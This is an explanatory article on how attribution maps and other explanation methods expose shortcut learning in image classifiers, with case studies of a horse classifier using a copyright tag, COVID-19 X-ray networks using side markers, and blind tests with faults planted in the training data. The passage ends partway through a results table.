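# Making the explanations of image classifiers understandable to people, and using them to align the classifiers

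## What it means to explain an image classifier to a person

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each label in a fixed list, such as "horse", "car" or "tennis ball". Its answer is the label with the highest score. Engineers use such networks in medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and surveillance. The network computes the scores through a very long chain of arithmetic, and nobody can tell from the numbers in it why a picture got its label. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to show people what such decisions are based on. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls a system interpretable if it can give a person an explanation in terms that the person understands, so even an accurate explanation fails if nobody can understand it.

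### From pixels to label scores

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) describes a classifier as two functions, $\hat{y} = g(f(x))$. The function $f$ turns the picture $x$ into features. A feature is a pattern inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction in its activations, that responds to something in images. The function $g$, called the head, turns the features into label scores. In the simplest case, the head computes each label's score by multiplying the strength of each feature by a weight for that label and adding up the results.

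Convolutional networks compute their features with filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and sums the products. These sums form a feature map, which shows roughly where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. A rule called ReLU sets negative values to zero, and pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps.

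Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined what the layers of a convolutional network learn to respond to. They trained a network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes and collected, for a sample of features, the nine image patches that produced the strongest responses. Second-layer features responded to corners and edges, and third-layer features to textures such as mesh. Some fourth-layer features responded to dog faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer features to whole objects such as keyboards. The patches for one fifth-layer feature seemed to have little in common, but tracing the response back to the pixels showed that the feature responded to grass in the background.

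*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches, for example 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. One extra vector, the classification token, joins the sequence. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, and at the end the head computes the label scores from the classification token alone. Self-attention can combine information from opposite corners of the picture in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers a small neighbourhood. A vector deep in a transformer may therefore carry information from anywhere in the picture, which makes it harder to tie a feature to a place.

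### Forms of explanation

The most common visual explanation is the attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map, which shows how much each region of an image contributed to a classifier's score. The viewer still has to guess which property of a region mattered. A bright patch on a horse's neck could mean that the classifier used the mane, the colour of the coat, or the texture of the hair.

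Example images, such as the nine patches that Zeiler and Fergus collected for each feature, instead leave the viewer to work out what they share. The viewer can get this wrong when a feature responds to grass in the background, because a person would naturally look at the objects in the foreground.

A prototype is a reference image, or part of one, that the classifier compares with each new picture. For example, the score for a bird species might depend on how closely a wing in the photograph resembles a stored wing. Explanations by named concepts instead use words, such as "mane" or "striped", and give a number for how much each concept contributes. In a concept bottleneck network, the head receives only the concept scores. Someone has to choose the vocabulary, and if it doesn't include the word "tag", the explanations cannot show that a classifier depends on tags.

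Attribution maps and example images are usually post-hoc explanations, which researchers compute for an already trained classifier without changing it. Prototypes and concept bottlenecks are usually part of the classifier's design. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that calling a design "inherently interpretable" is a claim, and that the design needs the same testing as a post-hoc method.

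### How attribution maps work

The most direct way to find out what a region of an image contributed to the classifier's output is to cover it. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball and recorded the output at each position. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". This method is slow because the network has to process the image again for every position of the square.

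Gradient methods need only one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the formula for gradient-times-input:

$$R_i^c(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is one input, $S_c$ is the score for label $c$, and the derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly. The product $R_i^c$ is the credit the input receives.

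A toy classifier makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that it has two inputs, a photographer's tag and a mane, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and that

$$S_{\text{horse}} = 3 \times \text{tag} + 1 \times \text{mane}.$$

A real horse classifier came to rely on a copyright tag. Suppose a similar classifier gives a score of 4 to a picture with both a tag and a mane. The gradient is 3 for the tag and 1 for the mane, and both inputs are 1. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the tag 3 points of credit and the mane 1, or 75% and 25% of the score. In a picture with a mane and no tag, the tag's gradient is still 3, but its input is 0, so it gets no credit. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to an input, and multiplying by the input gives the amount that input added to the score.

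*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) explains that the credits in a linear classifier like this one always add up to the score. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) shows that when the score is linear, a concept gets the same credit whether you compute it by adding the concept to an empty baseline, removing it from the full picture, or multiplying gradient by input.

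Deep networks are not linear, so this agreement does not hold for them. If the toy score is changed to $4 \times \text{tag} \times \text{mane}$, the two cues count only together. A picture with both still scores 4. Removing either cue lowers the score to 0, so removal credits each with 4, for a total of 8. Gradient-times-input gives the same inflated total. Adding either cue alone to an empty picture leaves the score at 0. Ancona and colleagues proved, for the methods they compared, that no such set of credits can match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs unless the model behaves linearly. One number per input cannot show how inputs interact, so an attribution map of a deep network is always a partial account.

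Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, where features respond to parts of objects and the feature maps still preserve their positions. Grad-CAM has two steps:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{i,j}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ is its number of cells, and $y^c$ is the score for label $c$ before it is converted to a probability. The first formula averages the gradient over all cells of a feature map to get that map's weight for the label. The second multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results, and sets negative totals to zero. If a feature map with weight 3 responded to tags and another with weight 1 responded equally strongly to manes, the resulting picture would be bright at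 the tag and dim at the mane. The picture is coarse. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which they stretched to the size of the photograph.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier used. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to people, and researchers often measure it as overlap with regions that people marked. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two separate, and the toy classifier shows why. An explanation that gives the tag 75% of the credit is faithful, but it looks wrong to people because a tag is not part of a horse. A map that highlights only the mane looks right but is unfaithful, since removing the mane lowers the score only from 4 to 3, while removing the tag lowers it to 1.

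Simulatability is how well a person can predict the classifier's output on new images after studying its explanations. The idea goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim's "forward simulation" task, in which people predict the output whether or not it is correct, and experimenters can turn it into a formal measure. Suppose the toy classifier answers "horse" at a score of 2 or more. Someone who believed the map of the mane would predict every answer correctly as long as tags and manes always appeared together, but would be wrong about a tagged photograph of a car, which scores 3, and an untagged horse, which scores 1. A false explanation can therefore still give high simulatability on a narrow set of images.

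Faithfulness does not guarantee simulatability either. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a fully faithful explanation could be the entire description of the network. The smallest standard model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 86 million parameters, and a list of them would not help a person predict the model's output. An explanation can also make prediction too easy. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) notes that some explanations, including those of the widely used method LIME, reveal the output, so a person can predict it without understanding the model.

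People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. Researchers instead alter the image and measure how the classifier's score changes. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography classifiers, describes a test that replaces between 1% and 20% of the breast pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, first starting with the pixels that the map ranks highest and then with those it ranks lowest. The score drops more in the first run if the map is faithful, and the average difference between the runs is zero if the map is uninformative. Such tests are imperfect because an altered image may resemble nothing in the training data and the result can depend on the replacement values. *Enhancing Understanding of Language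 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, still calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. Grad-CAM maps and plain gradients changed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method that passes only positive gradients back through the network, stayed almost the same and looked much like the output of an edge detector. Gradient-times-input maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. A viewer would have found these pictures sensible, although the network could no longer recognize birds.

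An explanation can get better at locating the relevant part of an image without becoming more faithful to the classifier. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-tumour classifier with and without an added objective that rewards consistent Grad-CAM maps when the scan is flipped or cropped. With the added objective, the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36.02% of scans, up from 27.24%. Of three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. The experiment used only one dataset and one random seed, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. More compact maps can even be less faithful. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a Grad-CAM variant called Grad-CAM++ drew compact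 maps around the fingers, but when the classifier received only the highlighted region, its confidence fell by 97.40% on average. The broader Grad-CAM maps described the classifier better because it used the whole hand.

### What researchers and practitioners want

Researchers mostly want explanations so that they can find out what a network has learned and debug it. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on further images from the same source but reached only 82% on the test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which made the team suspect a gender bias. A count of the search results confirmed it, as 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the class sizes the same, the retrained network reached 90% on a more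 balanced test set.

Practitioners have to decide when to rely on a particular answer. Wan and colleagues observe that a clinician typically needs an explanation of the individual diagnosis. Time also matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a bedside decision with the work of a scientist who can spend hours on a model's output. According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), users often want to know why the label was "husky" and not "shih-tzu", while most saliency maps show only the support for "husky". *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) examined the practitioner's perspective directly by showing mock-up explanations to people who use the bird-identification app Merlin.

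An explanation can help its users and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap marks random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers whose maps mark punctuation and would make better decisions, but a researcher debugging the model with the same maps would learn nothing about how it works.

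### Alignment of a classifier

A classifier is aligned to the extent that its decisions rest on the evidence its makers intended. The toy classifier is badly aligned even if it labels every training picture correctly, because it relies on the tag. The tag is a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation or a Clever Hans effect, which is a cue that goes with the label in the training data but is not the intended evidence. A faithful explanation can expose a shortcut that a plausible but unfaithful one might hide.

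Evidence that surprises people is not necessarily a shortcut. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, describes a case where a model answered correctly using the surface and lines of a sports court, while people attended to the players. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on what the makers wanted the model to use.

Representational alignment, a different property, is the extent to which a network's internal similarities between images match human similarity judgements. A network may represent horses as more like zebras than like cars, as people do, while its head gives most of the weight to a tag. Agreement with people's judgements can also mislead us about the evidence a network uses. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic people would rate images. The networks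 predicted the ratings well, but those in the VGG family did so mainly by tracking image quality. "Alignment" also refers to the much wider problem of making AI systems act as people intend, including systems that hold conversations and carry out tasks. A classifier only returns scores, and its alignment concerns the evidence behind them.

Researchers have no agreed test of "understandable", and the ten cases that follow use different ones. Some experimenters asked whether people could find a fault in a classifier, either accidental or deliberately planted. Others had people predict a classifier's output, separate its right answers from its wrong ones, or describe what a single feature responds to. Researchers have also scored overlap with human markings, condensed a classifier into ten pictures, and tested whether clinicians diagnose better with attribution maps. When the aim is to correct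 a classifier or train it to see more as people do, the test is whether the network changes in the intended direction.

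## A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, including horses, boats and aeroplanes. Researchers used it for years to compare image classifiers. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) found that a classifier trained on these photographs recognised some of the horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined the same classifier more closely and also found a shortcut in a deep network.

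The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to understand language and do arithmetic. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to the facial expressions of the people who questioned him, and he could not answer without seeing a face.

### Which classifier used the tag

The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher-vector classifier, which is an older design and not a deep network. It describes the edges in each small patch of a picture with a fixed formula, compares the patches with 256 typical patterns, and turns the differences into a long list of numbers. It does this for the whole picture and again for seven parts of it, such as the bottom-left quarter. For each class, it then multiplies the numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. Because each part of the picture has its own weights, a pattern can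 count towards "horse" in the bottom-left quarter and nowhere else.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared this classifier with a deep convolutional network. The network had already learned 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection, and they trained it further on PASCAL VOC. The two were almost equally good at finding horses. Average precision is 100% when a classifier ranks every picture with a horse above every picture without one. The Fisher-vector classifier scored 80.45% and the network scored 81.60%.

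The deep network's attribution maps highlighted the horse and rider, while many of the Fisher-vector maps highlighted the bottom-left corner, where the researchers found the tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Those pictures came from an online archive of horse photographs by Lothar Lenz. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) reprints some of them and credits him. Nobody had reported the tags before, although the pictures were part of a standard benchmark.

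The researchers then edited a few pictures. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". Across the test set, the Fisher-vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with a tag than in pictures without one, while the tag made little difference to the deep network.

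Most horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have used other evidence as well. Many of these pictures came from riding tournaments, and the maps highlighted the hurdles. The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues think the deep network did not rely on the tag because it had already been trained on ImageNet, which has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel", a type of horse. The network already had features that responded to horses, and it only had to learn from PASCAL VOC which features went with which label.

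### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced. LRP starts with the score for a label and passes it back through the classifier, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share. The shares are called relevance. Under the conservation rule, no relevance may appear or disappear on the way:

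$$\sum_p R_p = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(k)} = \sum_j R_j^{(k+1)} = \dots = f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score, $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$, and $R_i^{(k)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $k$. The rule fixes the total but does not determine how to divide it. The basic formula divides each unit's relevance in proportion to what the units below contributed to it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

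The contribution $z_{ij}$ is the activation $a_i$ of the lower unit multiplied by the weight $w_{ij}$ of its connection to the upper unit $j$.

Suppose a small network has two inputs, a tag and a mane, both equal to 1, and two units, A and B, in the next layer. Unit A receives 3 from the tag and 1 from the mane, so its activation is 4. Unit B receives 1 from each, so its activation is 2. The horse score is the sum of twice A's activation and B's activation, which is 10. A contributed 8 points of this score and B contributed 2, so their relevances are 8 and 2. A passes three quarters of its 8 points to the tag and one quarter to the mane, and B divides its 2 points equally between them.

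| Input | Relevance from A | Relevance from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Mane | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Gradient-times-input would also give 7 and 3 here. Anders and colleagues point out that, with suitable rules, LRP can reproduce several other attribution methods, including gradient-times-input and Grad-CAM.

The basic formula produces very large values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 5 from one input and −4.9 from another, the formula divides by their sum, 0.1. One point of relevance then becomes 50 points for the first input and −49 for the second. These still add up to 1, but they would dominate the map. A common remedy is to add a number $\epsilon$ to the denominator. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, the inputs get 5 and −4.9, which is more reasonable, but these add up to only 0.1, so 0.9 points of relevance are lost.

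In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues chose this remedy for the Fisher-vector classifier because it gave the best maps in a test of faithfulness. They replaced the measurements from the picture with random ones, starting where the map showed the most relevance, and the score fell faster than when they replaced them in random order. But the remedy breaks the conservation rule, so the maps that exposed the tag did not add up exactly to the score. Conservation makes a map easier to read as a division of the score, but it doesn't guarantee that the division is a good one.

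### Grouping the maps with SpRAy

A person can inspect a few dozen maps, but not one for every picture and label in a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar maps so that a person can look at a few examples from each group. It has five steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells and found similar groups with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
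3. Link each map to the few maps that resemble it most.
4. Look for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to the rest.
5. Have a person inspect the pictures and maps in each group.

The fourth step uses spectral clustering. Let $W$ be a table with a 1 for every pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let $D$ be a diagonal table of each map's number of links. The method computes the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. If 60 maps formed one connected group and 40 formed another, two eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so researchers look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump to larger values.

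The eigenvalues for the Fisher-vector classifier's horse maps jumped clearly after the third and the fourth. The researchers identified four groups of maps. One highlighted a horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. When they clustered the photographs instead, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The tag dominates the maps but covers so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two photographs are.

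SpRAy does not name or judge the groups it finds, so Lapuschkin and colleagues' claim that it summarises the classifier's strategies without human interaction is true only of the grouping. When Anders and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer software, they saw small groups separate from the main group of horse maps, and no such groups for birds. They had to open the pictures to see that each small group had its own version of the copyright notice.

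### The shortcut in the deep network

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed the sounder of the two. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had extended each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels at its edges. Photographs of aeroplanes often have plain sky at the top and bottom, where this padding added strips of uniform blue. In one small group of aeroplane maps, the relevance was concentrated on these strips. The researchers had already inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

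They checked the finding by filling the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, while a uniform sky blue lowered it only slightly. In pictures without aeroplanes, uniform strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was limited, since most of the relevance in aeroplane pictures still fell on the aeroplane.

SpRAy works best when a shortcut always appears in roughly the same place. *Ensuring medical AI safety* describes it as limited to well-localised biases, and Delzer and Bender (2026) found in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that it struggles with complex features and severe imbalance between groups. SpRAy is therefore well suited to finding a tag in a corner or strips along the edges, but a shortcut such as a picture's overall colour or sharpness would be harder to find.

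### Whether people notice a snowy background

Experts studying their own classifiers found the tag. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran an early test of whether other people would notice a shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

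The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right about eight, and its two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, which hides different parts of a picture, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The explanations highlighted the snow, and the students answered the same questions again.

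| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the study was small and had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. Some students might have thought of the snow anyway when asked again. The two mistakes were also clues to it, and 12 students had already mentioned it. Later researchers used planted faults to test the harder question of whether explanations reveal faults that nobody suspects.

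### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In 2020, several research teams reported that deep networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained convolutional networks in the same way to find out what they relied on. The positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, gathered mainly from scientific publications and websites. The negative images came from a set of 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two collections to predict the disease.

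The networks did well on new images from these two collections but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. This drop suggested that the networks relied on shortcuts, but there were other possible explanations. For example, the positive training images came mostly from scientific publications and might have shown clearer signs of the disease than the positive Spanish images, whose labels came from laboratory tests. DeGrave and colleagues counted the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. It also remained when they used simpler models.

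Attribution maps showed which shortcuts the networks might be using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers then trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the brightness of the lungs, which can be a real sign of COVID-19, but it often added or removed side markers too.

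To test the markers directly, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about a million for the negative image and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the odds for the negative image by more than the marker did, and none lowered the odds for the positive image by more. This is strong evidence that the networks used the markers, although the reported figures come from a single pair of images.

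Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

### Test accuracy and human judgement

Measuring accuracy on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures could not have revealed any of these faults. The tag was about as common among the horses in the PASCAL VOC test set as in the training set, so using it improved the test result. The COVID-19 networks likewise did well on test images that had the same differences between collections as the training images.

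Testing on data from another source is a better check, but it can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can still recognise a patient's sex and the direction the X-rays passed through the body in images from new hospitals. If the disease is more common in one sex at both the original and the new hospital, a network can use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test.

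An attribution map can expose such a shortcut only if someone recognises it as one. LRP assigns relevance to a tag in the same way as to a mane, so the person looking at the map has to know that a copyright notice is not part of a horse. The tag was easy to recognise as a shortcut, but water is less clear-cut, because boats are usually on water and a classifier's maker might accept it as supporting evidence. The COVID-19 maps also highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, and it takes some knowledge of radiology to see that doctors do not routinely look there for signs of the disease.

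## Blind tests with faults planted in the training data

The researchers who found the copyright tag had no list of the classifier's faults, so nobody knows how many other shortcuts their maps failed to reveal. An experimenter who plants a shortcut knows in advance what the explanations should reveal. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a signal added to the pictures, then tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know about it.

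A shortcut is known if the user already suspects it and can check for it, for example by computing attribution maps for pictures with a tag. It is unknown if the user does not know what to look for and may not have any pictures that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag.

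### Planting and confirming a fault

The team used hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three signals to the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on the pictures of children before puberty. They call the tag and the stripes visible and the blur non-visible.

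A network might ignore such a signal, so the team measured how much each network relied on it:

$$SC = P\big(\hat{y}(x_s) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is a picture without the signal, $x_s$ is the same picture with the signal added, $\hat{y}$ is the network's label, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. Suppose a network gives 100 hand X-rays some label other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 90 of these labels to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The team called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85, and clean if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

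### Missed signals and false alarms in attribution maps

The team compared maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. It is 1 for identical images, and they read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Let $E_f$ and $E_c$ be the maps from a faulty and a clean network, $x_s$ and $x$ a picture with and without the signal, $g$ an ideal map that highlights only the signal, and $S$ the similarity. The four measures are:

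| Measure | Formula | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection (K-SSD) | $S(E_f(x_s),\, g)$ | The map shows the signal that the faulty network uses |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | $S(E_f(x),\, E_c(x))$ | On ordinary pictures, the faulty network's maps look normal |
| False alarm (FAM) | $S(E_c(x_s),\, E_f(x_s))$ | The clean network's maps look like the faulty network's |
| False alarm against the ideal map (FAM-GT) | $S(E_c(x_s),\, g)$ | The map shows a signal that the clean network ignores |

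They tested four attribution methods. Besides plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, these were SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a picture, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the picture. The results for the hand X-rays were:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
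| K-SSD, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| K-SSD, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| CCM, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| FAM, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| FAM-GT, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps showed the tag fairly well when the picture contained it, but they failed to reveal the blur, for which K-SSD was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all three collections. Even an ideal map would only highlight the background, leaving the viewer to work out that its sharpness mattered.

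The maps also highlighted tags that the network did not use. In the dog photographs, FAM-GT (0.73 to 0.81) was about as high as K-SSD (0.71 to 0.88), so a user who saw a highlighted tag could not have told whether the network relied on it. Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely changed in the 2018 weight-randomisation test, was the best at showing a known tag but also gave the most false alarms.

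The evidence on unknown signals is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the CCM values that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. That conclusion fits Guided Backpropagation, which scored between 0.64 and 0.75, but the other methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is only weak similarity on the team's own scale. The faulty networks' maps differed from the clean networks' maps. However, the evidence lacks a comparison between two clean networks, whose maps also differ if they start from different random weights. Without that comparison, a CCM of 0.37 could mean either that the fault changed the maps or that any two networks would differ this much.

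### Concepts and influential training pictures

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a label's score depends on a concept chosen by the user. The user collects pictures that show the concept, and a simple linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal activations for these pictures from those for other pictures. The classifier's weights give a direction $v$ in the activations $h$. The sensitivity of the score $S_k$ for label $k$ to the concept is

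$$\nabla_h S_k(x) \cdot v,$$

which is positive if moving the activations towards the concept raises the score. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, along with the planted signals.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps. It detected the blur poorly even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as wrists and joints, the scores did not differ significantly between faulty and clean networks, so a user who didn't think to test for the planted signal would have had no warning. A related method, ACE, finds its own concepts by cutting pictures into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

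Influence functions explain a prediction by ranking the training pictures according to how much each affected it. For a test picture with a tag, the faulty networks' rankings contained more tagged training pictures, but the user had to choose a tagged test picture to see this. The rankings could also give false reassurance. A common check is whether the top-ranked pictures belong to the same class as the test picture, and the planted signals improved the result.

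### The user study

The team then asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants were warned about possible spurious signals and others were not, and they saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures, or only the classifier's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

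| | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had received a warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know the signal. The ratings are a little more favourable, since even without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3 and left that of the clean one at 4. The two methods may have made people more cautious, but a rating of 3 would not keep a faulty classifier out of a hospital.

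### Detecting faults by training a classifier on the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between kinds of explanation. When they tested the measures on made-up heatmaps, maps of pure noise scored almost as high as ideal maps on K-SSD (0.965 against 1.000) and slightly higher on CCM (0.996 against 0.991). A map that contains no information can therefore get a high similarity score.

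In their own test, a second classifier takes the place of the user. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks and computed explanations for them. They then trained the second classifier to tell faulty networks from clean ones using the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and measured its accuracy on the remaining 30 of each. This accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5.

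The score has a basis in information theory. If faulty and clean networks are equally common and the second classifier is as good as possible, its average error $\ell$, measured in bits, is

$$\ell \simeq 1 - D_{JS},$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if faulty and clean networks produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because their classifiers were rarely good enough for the formula to hold.

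The tests used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted faults were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole picture. Integrated Gradients produced the heatmaps.

| Explanation | dSprites: square | Stripe | Noise | 3dshapes: square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
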